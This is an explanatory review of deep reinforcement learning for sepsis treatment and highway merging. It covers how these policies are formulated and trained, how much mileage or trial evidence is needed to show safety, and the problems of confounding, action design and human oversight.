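# Safety, interpretability and reproducibility of deep reinforcement learning in healthcare and autonomous driving

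## How deep reinforcement learning works and how medicine and driving use it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards and penalties, without being given the right answer at each step. The program takes an action, the situation changes, and a reward or penalty follows, sometimes much later. Over many repetitions, the program shifts towards the actions that led to higher total rewards. The standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), identifies trial and error and delayed reward as the field's distinguishing features. Deep reinforcement learning adds a neural network, an adjustable mathematical function with thousands to billions of parameters, which lets the program work from raw, detailed inputs such as camera images or a full set of patient measurements.

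Deep reinforcement learning's best-known successes came in games. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* (Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) mentions Atari video games and the defeat of a top human player at Go. Anyone who doubts a game-playing program can safely play it again, but a mistake during learning in a hospital or on a road can injure someone, so developers have to gather much of their evidence before the program acts. The method still attracts interest in both fields because treatment and driving are sequences of decisions in which each choice affects what comes next. *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), a survey of healthcare applications, distinguishes predicting "what will happen", as ordinary predictive models do, from deciding "what should be done", as doctors must.

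### The decision problem, in a hospital and on a slip road

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (descriptions of the situation), a set of actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. At each time step the program observes a state s and takes an action a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the program receives a reward r. The program chooses its actions using a policy, written π, which maps observations to actions.

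"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include any history that still matters. For example, two patients with the same blood pressure may have very different prospects if one has been at that level for an hour and the other for two days. Unless the state includes the duration, the model can't tell them apart.

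The most studied medical example is sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by severe infection. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. How much fluid and vasopressor a patient needs is uncertain, and practice varies widely. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician*, a reinforcement learning model that appeared in 2018, set the pattern for most later sepsis work. Its state summarises 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, demographics and treatment already given. Each time step lasts four hours, and the action is a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor for that period, each at one of five levels. Level 1 is no drug, and levels 2 to 5 each cover a quarter of the remaining recorded doses.

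| Level | Intravenous fluid (mL over 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute, as norepinephrine) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Five dose levels of each drug combine to make 25 possible actions. The reward is zero until the end of the patient's record, then +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. Each record covers up to 72 hours, so the algorithm has to evaluate as many as 18 dosing decisions from a single final reward.

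The driving example is a car that has to merge into traffic from a slip road. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) studies this in dense traffic moving at around 5 metres per second, where gaps can be shorter than 2 metres and the car often cannot merge unless another driver lets it in. The state consists of the car's own position, speed and acceleration, plus the position and speed of up to four neighbouring cars. There are seven actions. Five change the acceleration by −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1 metre per second squared, one brakes hard, and one resets the acceleration to zero. The reward is −1 for a collision and +1 for reaching a point 50 metres beyond the merge. Between decisions, the simulator moves every car forward by a short fixed time step, taken here as half a second for illustration.

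Other teams define merging differently. In *Z-Merge* (2025), the state also includes the average speed and density of traffic in whole zones of the road, and the reward has separate terms for efficiency, safety and comfort. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) adds a reward for completing the merge. Because of these differences, a high success rate on one version of the task is weak evidence of success on another.

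In both medicine and driving, the agent has incomplete information about the state. A chart captures only part of what is happening in a patient's body, and no sensor measures whether the driver behind is willing to yield. Researchers call a decision problem with this kind of hidden information a partially observable Markov decision process. Bouton and colleagues gave each simulated driver a cooperation level between 0 and 1. The car used each neighbour's movements to estimate the probability that the neighbour would cooperate. A policy given these estimates did better than one given only positions and speeds.

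### Return, value and the Q-learning update

The program's aim is to maximise the return, the discounted sum of rewards from the present step t onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The merging car uses γ = 0.95, so a bonus 20 steps away is worth 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of its full value, and one 40 steps away about 13%. The car therefore gains by merging sooner, even though the reward has no term for time. The AI Clinician uses γ = 0.99. Survival 18 steps ahead keeps about 83% of its value, so a death on the third day counts nearly as much as a death on the first.

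A value function gives the expected return. The most important one here is the action-value function, Q(s, a), which gives the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If the program had the correct Q for the best possible policy, it could look up the values of all 25 dose pairs for the patient's current state and choose the pair with the highest value.

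Q-learning is a way of finding those numbers from experience. The program starts with arbitrary estimates. After each step it has four pieces of information: the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then makes this correction:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the next state, and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. Suppose the current estimate for a moderate dose of fluid in some state is 40. No reward arrives during the next four hours, and the best estimate in the patient's new state is 60. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.4. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 41.94. Repeated over thousands of patients, these corrections spread the effect of the final +100 or −100 backwards, one step at a time, to the estimates for the first dose.

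A deep reinforcement learning agent has to try many different actions, including ones that look poor at first, to learn from their results. This is called exploration. In a common approach, the agent takes a random action some fraction of the time and the best-looking action otherwise. Bouton and colleagues used this approach to train a car to merge, reducing the random fraction to 1% by the end of training. Even so, when they trained the car directly in dense traffic, it learned to sit still in the merge lane, which avoided crashes but meant it never merged. They solved this by starting the training in lighter traffic, where random attempts sometimes succeeded, and gradually adding cars.

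### What the neural network replaces

In its original form, Q-learning keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every action. The AI Clinician, the best-known medical example, used such a table, so it is not deep reinforcement learning. It sorted patients' measurements into 750 clusters and treated each cluster as one state. With 25 possible actions, the table has 750 × 25 = 18,750 entries. The drawback is that all patients in a cluster get the same recommendation, regardless of the differences between them.

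Tables also grow out of hand quickly. Ten measurements cut into ten levels each already produce ten billion states, and a camera image contains far more than ten measurements. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the measurements as input and produces a Q estimate for every action. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to shrink the squared gap between the estimate and the target:

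L(θ) = ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

Here θ⁻ stands for an older copy of the parameters. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that without this copy, every adjustment to the network would also move its training target, and training could become unstable. To help keep training stable, the program also stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive moments in traffic are too similar. The networks can be small. Bouton and colleagues' merging policy had two layers, of 64 and 32 nodes, and trained on three million steps in about 40 minutes.

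For sepsis, a network removes the need for clusters. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) uses 44 measurements over the last 24 hours, in six four-hour steps, and treats both doses as continuous quantities instead of five levels.

Continuous actions need a different algorithm, because comparing every possible dose or steering angle to find the best is impractical. Actor–critic methods train two functions, usually as two networks. The actor is the policy and outputs an action or a probability for each action. The critic estimates values, and the actor shifts towards actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate. Proximal policy optimisation, a popular method that can use an actor and a critic, also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

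A network produces a Q estimate for any input, including a patient unlike anyone in its training data. This ability to generalise is the reason for using a network, but it is also a hazard, because the estimate does not indicate whether the training data contained thousands of similar cases or none.

### Where the experience comes from

In online learning, the policy collects new experience by acting, which in medicine would mean trying out treatments on real patients. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, call this impractical because it would expose patients to risks that only a formal trial could justify.

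A simulator lets the program learn online without putting anyone at risk, so the merging car can crash thousands of times in software. What it learns is only as good as the simulated traffic, and the other drivers have to respond to what the car does, which is called closed-loop simulation. In a replay of recorded traffic, no driver would brake for a car that edged into a gap. Medicine has some simulators too, including the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies before human trials of insulin-delivery algorithms.

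Offline learning uses only a fixed set of recorded decisions. In the sepsis records, the behaviour policy, meaning the policy that produced the data, is the combined practice of the clinicians who treated those patients. Q-learning can use such records because its update uses the highest estimated value among the possible next actions, whatever the clinician did next. But those actions include doses that no clinician gave to a patient in that state, and if the value of one is overestimated, the learned policy may recommend it. An offline program can't correct the overestimate by trying the dose, as an online program would.

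Imitation learning can also use these records. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, a network learns to predict the dose the clinician gave or the path the human driver took. Because training uses no reward, a treatment that preceded a death counts as much as one that preceded a recovery. Reinforcement learning uses the outcome to distinguish them, so it can in principle improve on the people in the records. But a misleading pattern can also lead it away from sound practice, whereas a cloned policy tends to stay close to what people do, including their mistakes. Many systems combine the two methods.

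### Medicine and driving in late 2026

Medical research on reinforcement learning has grown quickly, but most of it has not been tested on patients. Frommeyer and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of individualised treatment from 2014 to 2024, concentrated in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health, and found that the number of studies rose sharply after 2020. Of 50 offline learning studies that Frost and colleagues examined, 45 evaluated their policies only on historical data, and just three had reached a prospective trial in people.

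Sepsis research is a typical example. Its algorithms have changed much more than the data they learn from. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (November 2026) keeps the grid of 25 actions, and one of the policies it compares replaces the AI Clinician's clusters with a Q-network. Its patients come from MIMIC-III, the database of Boston intensive care records that the AI Clinician also learned from, and those records end in 2012.

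Much academic research on reinforcement learning for driving is done in simulation, while commercial developers combine it with other methods to build services that run on real roads. Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 papers that used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and found that more than 80% relied on model-free methods, which learn from experience without first building a model of how the world changes. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, relied heavily on human driving data for years and now trains its driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*.

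A deployed car never relies on reinforcement learning alone. It also needs components that turn sensor readings into a picture of the road and catch bad decisions. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. It also argues that failures would be hard to understand if a single network ran from pixels to steering. Even research systems for the merging task are often layered this way. In *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025), Li, Yuan and colleagues use a learned policy only to pick the manoeuvre, such as accelerating or changing lane. A conventional controller computes the steering and acceleration, and a shield checks each manoeuvre before it takes effect and replaces any that it predicts would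 end in a collision.

The layers do not make the system reliable everywhere. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that in November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing repeated incursions into active construction zones. The company then suspended commercial freeway rides in every market where it offered them. Waymo said its recent construction-zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions. These incidents alone are not evidence for or against reinforcement learning, because the fault could lie in perception, the maps, the learned policy or the check that should have prevented them.

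### Safety, interpretability and reproducibility

Safety means keeping the harm a policy causes within a stated limit, both while it learns and once people rely on it. Safe exploration is the part of safety that applies during learning.

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what a policy does and why. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the decision. An explanation may be plausible enough for a doctor or engineer to accept without being faithful.

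Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and code, and replicability means getting a consistent result from new data or a new implementation. Both are difficult in deep reinforcement learning. Frommeyer and colleagues point to the variability of the algorithms, randomness in the environment, dependence on many settings and a shortage of standard benchmarks. Changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, can produce a different policy.

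Researchers often study these problems separately, but a failure in one can hide a failure in another. In the sepsis records, for example, some patients were on high doses of vasopressors when their doctors judged further treatment futile and stopped the drugs, and the patients died soon after. The AI Clinician's designers tried to identify and remove these patients because the doctors were no longer aiming at survival. If another team left them in, its training data would include very sick patients for whom "no vasopressor" preceded a penalty of −100. The policy would learn to avoid that action in such states and might recommend vasopressors to patients whom the drugs would harm.

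That is a safety failure, and the usual tests could miss it. A score calculated from the same records would reward the policy for avoiding those deaths. An analysis of which measurements influence the policy might rank blood pressure and signs of organ failure highest, which would reassure most clinicians. But the ranking would not show them that the preference comes from patients whose doctors had stopped trying to save them. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry* makes a related criticism of sepsis research, arguing that standard metrics measure how well a policy imitates recorded behaviour and cannot detect whether it follows clinical principles. It proposes altering a patient's measurements in a controlled way and checking the policy's response against treatment guidelines.

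Repeating the study might expose the error, depending on the second team's method. If they run the original code on the original data with the same seed, they should get the same bad policy, and the result will look reliable. If they prepare the data themselves and remove the patients whose treatment had stopped, they will probably get different recommendations, but they will then have to work out whether the difference came from removing those patients, another choice in the preparation, or chance. Chance is a serious possibility because the AI Clinician's designers built 500 candidate models from different random selections of the data and kept the one whose estimated performance had the best lower bound. Imperial College London has released the code, but its licence agreements do not allow it to share the patient data, so anyone repeating the study has to get the records from the data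 providers.

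## Working out how much evidence a high-stakes policy needs

Safety, interpretability and reproducibility carry more weight in healthcare and driving than in advertising or games, because trying out a policy in a hospital or on a road is slow and dangerous. Testing is cheap in games and advertising. A company can, for example, show two versions of an advert to a million visitors and count the clicks the same evening. It doesn't need to know why the policy works, or whether a second training run would produce a similar one, because a bad policy soon scores badly and does little damage. Developers of medical and driving policies have to rely instead on limits to what the policy can do, explanations of its decisions and repeated training runs that agree.

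Serious harm is permanent, whereas later wins can make up for a lost game. Unless the designers prevent it, later rewards can also offset injuries in the return. Bouton and colleagues' merging car received −1 for a collision and +1 for a completed merge. Ignoring discounting, a policy that crashes in 10% of its attempts and merges in the other 90% scores 0.8 on average, while one that never leaves the slip road scores 0. Trying to merge therefore scores higher on average than waiting whenever the chance of a crash is below one half. As a result, a training score can keep rising while the policy remains far too dangerous for a real road.

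Real-world decisions also can't be replayed from the same starting point, as they can in a simulator. Once a patient has received one dose, nobody can see what a different dose would have done, and any harm carries over into the next decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that AI in the physical world has no "reboot or reload or refresh".

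A passenger agrees to ride in a driverless car, but many of the other people at risk, such as a child crossing the street, never agreed to take part. Companies also test adverts on people who haven't agreed to it, but a badly chosen advert doesn't physically injure anyone. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* describes a December 2025 letter in which the Austin school district told Waymo that its cars had driven past stopped school buses at least 19 times that school year, including five times after a software update that was supposed to fix the fault.

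### The price of random exploration

Suppose a sepsis policy learned online in the simplest way, by giving a random dose 5% of the time. It would make 18 decisions per patient over 72 hours, one every four hours. The chance that none of them is random is 0.95¹⁸, or about 40%, so about 60% of patients would get at least one random dose.

Some of those doses would be harmless, but a fifth of the AI Clinician's 25 dose pairs include the highest level of vasopressor. Each decision would therefore have a 1% chance of selecting that level without regard to the patient's blood pressure. Over 18 decisions, about one patient in six would receive at least one such dose.

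Giving patients random doses in this experiment would yield very little information. A thousand patients would receive about 900 random doses in total, while the AI Clinician's table has 18,750 combinations of state and dose. Even if the random doses were spread evenly across the table, trying each combination once would take about 21,000 patients, more than 12,000 of whom would receive at least one random dose. A single trial would reveal almost nothing about a dose's effect, because the patient may live or die for other reasons.

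A car that makes ten decisions a second and randomises 5% of them takes a random action every two seconds on average. Hard braking is one of the seven actions in the merging task, so it would come up at random about every 14 seconds. A tenth of a second of braking barely slows the car. To find out what braking does, the car would have to hold the brake for longer, which endangers the driver behind.

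No responsible team would run either experiment, and later methods of safe exploration aim to reduce the harm done while a policy learns. Learning from old records avoids that harm, but the resulting policy may overvalue treatments that the records don't contain. In *Delphi*, a paper on a system for recommending sepsis treatment, Tao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out that penalising unfamiliar treatments corrects this but can also rule out rare ones that would have helped.

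### What a record without deaths can show

Once training is over, the problem becomes one of counting rare events. Suppose an event has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. It works for samples larger than about 30. After 100 operations with no deaths, a surgeon can rule out a death rate above 3%, but not one of 2%. If 300 patients follow a dosing policy and none has a serious drug reaction, the true rate could still be 1%.

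*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the American road safety agency NHTSA, gives the latest full-year estimate for driving: 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. To show that its fatality rate is no worse than the 2025 figure, a driving policy would need to cover about 273 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.10 per 100 million). At a rounded rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance would be 250 million miles. If one death occurs during testing, the requirement at the 2025 rate rises to about 430 million miles.

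A fleet exactly as safe as the average human driver would have only a 5% chance of covering 273 million miles without a death. To have an 80% chance, its true death rate would have to be about 93% below the human one. So a death within that distance would not show that the fleet was less safe than human drivers.

The benchmark fatality rate also varies by year and by state. NHTSA gives a rate of 1.38 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2021, which would have required only 217 million miles. Its state estimates for 2025 range from 0.47 in Rhode Island, which would require about 638 million miles, to 1.59 in New Mexico, which would require about 189 million. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, although first-quarter rates are usually lower than those for the rest of the year.

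Deaths from sepsis are common, so the difficulty is different. It is hard to tell from old records which deaths the treatment caused and which would have happened anyway. If 20% of patients die under usual care and a policy would cut that to 18%, a randomised trial with the usual error limits (a 5% false positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) would need about 6,000 patients in each group, which is large but feasible. The 3/n rule still applies to rare side effects.

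### RAND's mileage estimates and their assumptions

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND, is the best-known version of the driving calculation. It uses American rates from 2013 to calculate how many miles of driving are needed to answer three increasingly demanding questions.

| What the test has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
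|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than this, with no such event during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate to within 20%, if its true rate equals this | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below this, if the car is truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All three rows use 95% confidence. The second distance is so much longer because precision depends on the number of events, and an estimate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. The third comes from this formula, where H is the human rate and λ the car's true rate:

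n = λ [ (1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ) ]²

The number 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. As the two death rates get closer, the denominator shrinks and the required distance grows without limit. A car with a death rate 5% below that of human drivers would need 215 billion miles. For a car with half the human death rate, the formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, but this approximation is poor when the test would produce only a few deaths. An exact calculation gives nearly 1.8 billion. Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving safety, gives a similar figure in The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* (2026). He says Waymo will have to drive a billion miles before anyone knows how its death rate compares.

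Most of Kalra and Paddock's assumptions make the test look shorter than it would be. They treated the human rate as a known constant, although it is an estimate that changes from year to year. They included motorcycles, which have a far higher death rate than cars, so a comparison with cars alone would need more miles. They also assumed a fully autonomous car that drives wherever a person can, which no robotaxi does.

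RAND's most outdated assumption is its fleet of 100 cars. Driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, they would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Waymo now has roughly 3,000 cars, according to The New Republic, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the company reached 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. At the pace RAND assumed, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months, but 11 billion would still take 17 years.

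Specialists disagree about how useful the calculation still is. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) called the study dated. He wrote that every software update or change in driving conditions may invalidate earlier experience, and that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering human baseline. Ladkin (2025) replied that he saw nothing dated in the questions or the answers, and that aerospace researchers had reached similar conclusions decades earlier. The two positions are compatible, because Koopman's objections mostly concern which miles a company may count, and they raise the requirement.

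Retraining can change a learned policy's behaviour, so 200 million miles driven by last year's network are, strictly, evidence only about that network. To use that evidence for a new version, a developer has to show that the two versions behave alike, which makes reproducibility part of the safety case.

Relevant earlier evidence can shorten the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should include prior knowledge in their estimates, because a deliberately cautious bound can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a team judges its simulations and earlier versions to be worth 200 million death-free miles. With a simple form of prior, the bound after n further death-free miles is 3/(200 million + n), and the car needs only 73 million more. This saving depends entirely on the team's judgement that the simulator and earlier versions resemble the new car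 on a real road.

Injuries and crashes are quicker to measure, as the table shows, and are useful evidence in their own right. But using them to predict deaths assumes that driverless cars have the same ratio of deaths to minor crashes as human drivers. This may not hold, because a car that avoids minor crashes may still fail badly in unusual situations.

### The cost of waiting

Waiting for evidence also causes avoidable deaths if the policy is better than what people do now. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), early release saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios the researchers ran. In one pair of scenarios, cars that are 10% safer when released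 in 2020 save 1.1 million American lives by 2070, and nearly perfect cars released in 2040 save 580,000. Early release saves more lives partly because the cars start earlier and partly because the researchers assumed that the cars improve faster with more driving.

The researchers' model calculates the consequences of the user's assumptions about how fast people will adopt the cars and how fast the cars will improve. It does not predict either rate. *The Enemy of Good* found that waiting could do about as well as deploying early if the cars improved quickly without wide deployment, which the report described as implausible. Such improvement looks less implausible now that Waymo trains its driving model in simulation, although simulated traffic can give misleading results. Adoption has been much slower than in the 2020 scenario. The New Republic cites a forecast that autonomous vehicles will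 make up 0.5% of the American light vehicle market by 2035.

A more serious problem is that nobody can tell when a car is 10% safer, so the argument for early release shows the value of such a car without helping anyone identify one. Showing an improvement of that size in the death rate would take about 51 billion miles, by the formula in *Driving to Safety*. RAND conceded that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given threshold. *Can Automated Vehicles Prove Themselves to Be Safe?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, also describes a field without agreed measures.

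Kalra herself warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry. She thought the right time to release autonomous vehicles was probably when they were between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of Nuro, an autonomous vehicle company, and said he had no influence on the work.

Other critics deny that the only choice is between robotaxis and today's death toll. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, argue that promoters neglect other ways to reduce road deaths and assume the cars would work in countries with very different roads. The New Republic lists roundabouts, street lighting and speed enforcement as cheap, proven measures. This is a good argument against spending road safety money on robotaxis, but a weaker one for keeping a safer car off the road, since a city can adopt these measures and allow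 the cars too.

In medicine, the argument for speed depends just as much on knowing which treatment is better. If the policy in the hypothetical sepsis trial lowered mortality, it would have prevented about 120 deaths among the 6,000 patients under usual care. If it instead raised mortality from 20% to 22%, there would be about 120 extra deaths among the patients treated under the policy. A hospital that skipped the trial to save time would expose every patient to the policy without knowing whether it prevents deaths or causes them.

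Defenders of early release also point out that people are erratic and hard to interpret. Doctors differ widely in how they treat sepsis, and few could say exactly why they chose one dose over another. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Slotkin (2026) argues that nearly all drivers think they are above average, so they compare machines with an idealised version of themselves. He is right that demanding a complete explanation from a policy but none from a doctor is a double standard. Still, a fault in a policy affects every ward or car that runs it, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average licensed 18-year-old. No single fault would justify a recall, but the roads could be much more dangerous than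 they are now.

Kalra and Paddock had already suggested learning from pilot studies before safety is certain, and changing regulations as results come in. Keeping the pilots small limits how many people a bad policy can hurt.

### Average drivers, best practice or no avoidable harm

How safe a vehicle must be to count as "as safe as a human" depends on which humans it is compared with. The average includes drunk drivers, and Kalra and Paddock cite a figure of 41% for the share of fatal crashes involving alcohol. Removing that share from the 2025 death rate, without changing the mileage, lowers the rate from 1.10 to about 0.65 and raises the required death-free mileage from 273 million to about 460 million miles. This adjustment is crude, since alcohol does not cause every crash in which someone has been drinking. Koopman adds that it is unfair to compare a new robotaxi on good roads at low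 speed with a population that includes 20-year-old cars in bad weather.

Some would even accept cars that are less safe than the average human driver. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) considered a "not quite there" standard, under which early deployment might save lives overall if it made the cars improve faster. Today's pedestrians would then bear extra risk for the sake of later road users, and the improvement may not come.

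Best practice is a higher standard, set by how a sober, attentive professional would drive or how a good intensive care team would treat a patient. Mileage statistics for such drivers are scarce, but experts can review individual decisions against this standard. Zero avoidable harm is stricter still, and no test can establish it in advance, because the 95% upper bound on the harm rate after n trials without harm is about 3/n, which never reaches zero. It is more useful after a crash, when investigators can ask whether the harm was avoidable. If another driver runs a red light and hits a robotaxi, Koopman would ask whether the robotaxi had time to stop, regardless of who was legally to blame. Answering that requires records and explanations that faithfully describe what the policy did.

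Koopman would replace the single number with several minimum requirements, so that a good score on one can't make up for a failure on another. For instance, average harm must be no worse than with comparable human-driven vehicles, and no identifiable group may face substantially more risk. He illustrates the second requirement by imagining that road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on crossings.

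This is the most convincing of the proposals, but it takes a lot of driving to verify. Koopman gives 7,522 pedestrian deaths for 2022, or about 0.24 per 100 million vehicle miles. By the 3/n rule, showing that a fleet is no worse for pedestrians alone would take nearly 1.3 billion miles without a pedestrian death. In practice, comparison with average drivers can serve as the statistical minimum, and experts can review individual decisions to cover what the statistics can't.

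### Advice to a clinician and a car with no driver

A policy that only gives advice can be introduced with less evidence, because someone can reject the advice. Suppose a policy makes a dangerous recommendation once in 1,000 decisions. If it acted alone, it would endanger about 1.8% of patients over 18 decisions each. If clinicians caught nine out of ten of those errors, the figure would fall to about 0.2%.

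Clinician review protects patients only if the clinician recognises bad advice, and the most dangerous advice may be the most plausible. Review also limits the benefit, because the policy can improve treatment only when the clinician accepts advice they initially disagree with. If they accept all of it, their review no longer protects patients. The evidence therefore has to cover the clinician and the policy working together, including whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice as well as accept good advice. Tao and colleagues asked eight intensive care doctors to rate treatments without telling them where the treatments came from. The doctors rated the system's recommendations 10.4% higher for safety than the treatments patients had received. These ratings show that doctors might accept the system's advice, but not that patients would do better on it.

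In a car with no driver, nobody on board can reject a bad decision in time, so the policy and its automatic checks have to meet the standard by themselves. Explanations mostly help engineers before a release and investigators after a crash. Remote staff can help a car that has stopped, but only if there are enough of them. Slotkin describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that knocked out traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and requests came in faster than the staff could answer. Cars stopped at dark intersections, sometimes several at the same one. None crashed, but a test with one car and one attentive operator would not have revealed the problem.

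## Defining the state, actions, timing and reward

Developers can make a policy unsafe before training starts if they define its task poorly. They choose which measurements make up the state, which actions are available, how often the policy decides and what earns a reward. Training then searches for a policy that earns a high reward under that definition. If the state omits how ill a patient is, or the reward penalizes a crash too lightly, more training won't correct the error.

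### State: what the records leave out

Unmeasured confounders can bias a policy learned from records. These are factors that affect both the choice of treatment and the outcome but are missing from the records. For example, doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, who also die more often. If the state doesn't capture how sick the patients were, the drugs appear to cause the deaths. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on learning from fixed data, gives an extreme example in which a naive program could infer that any drug may kill, only because doctors don't prescribe drugs to healthy people.

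Suppose a drug cuts the risk of death by a tenth in every patient, and doctors give it mostly to the severely ill:

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 288 of 800 (36%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Moderately ill | 18 of 200 (9%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| All | 306 of 1,000 (30.6%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

With the AI Clinician's reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death, the average return is 38.8 with the drug and 68 without it. If the state omits severity, the policy therefore learns to withhold the drug, even though it helps both the severely ill and the rest. A million more records from the same hospitals would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct this error. When the state includes severity, the average return is higher with the drug in both groups, at 28 versus 20 among the severely ill and 82 versus 80 among the rest.

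Real records contain many signs of severity but rarely all of them, since a doctor may act on the colour of a patient's skin or on what the family says. This favours a state with many features, and *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a study of stroke treatment, used 421. However, as features are added, fewer patients share similar values, so each estimate is based on less data. The AI Clinician took the opposite approach and grouped patient states into 750 clusters.

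In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) trained a network to compress the patient's history, with 38 measurements at each step, into 128 numbers. This keeps the history that a cluster loses, but a clinician can't read the numbers to check whether they reflect how ill the patient is.

Recorded driving has the same problem. If a driver brakes for a child whom the car's sensors missed, the log shows braking with no apparent cause. Learning online in a simulator avoids this confounding, because the policy chooses its own actions from the state it receives. But that state may be more accurate than a real car's perception system could provide. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy on exact information about its surroundings from the simulator.

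### Actions: what the policy is able to do

A short list of actions makes learning easier, but it can leave out the safe response. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2025), the policy chooses among nine combinations of acceleration and steering, and its strongest braking is 1 metre per second squared. The reward favours a speed of 15 metres per second. From that speed, the car would need 15 seconds and about 112 metres to stop, while braking at 6 metres per second squared would stop it in about 19 metres. More training could not teach this policy to make an emergency stop, because none of its actions brakes hard enough. Bouton and colleagues' merging car did have a separate action for hard braking.

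In sepsis, grouping doses into 25 pairs gives the algorithm more examples of each action but hides differences between doses. The AI Clinician's top fluid level covers both 600 millilitres and 3 litres in four hours. In Sun and Tang's version, the vasopressor action is the highest dose during the interval, so a ten-minute peak counts the same as a whole interval at that dose. Continuous doses avoid both problems but let the policy recommend amounts that no clinician gave.

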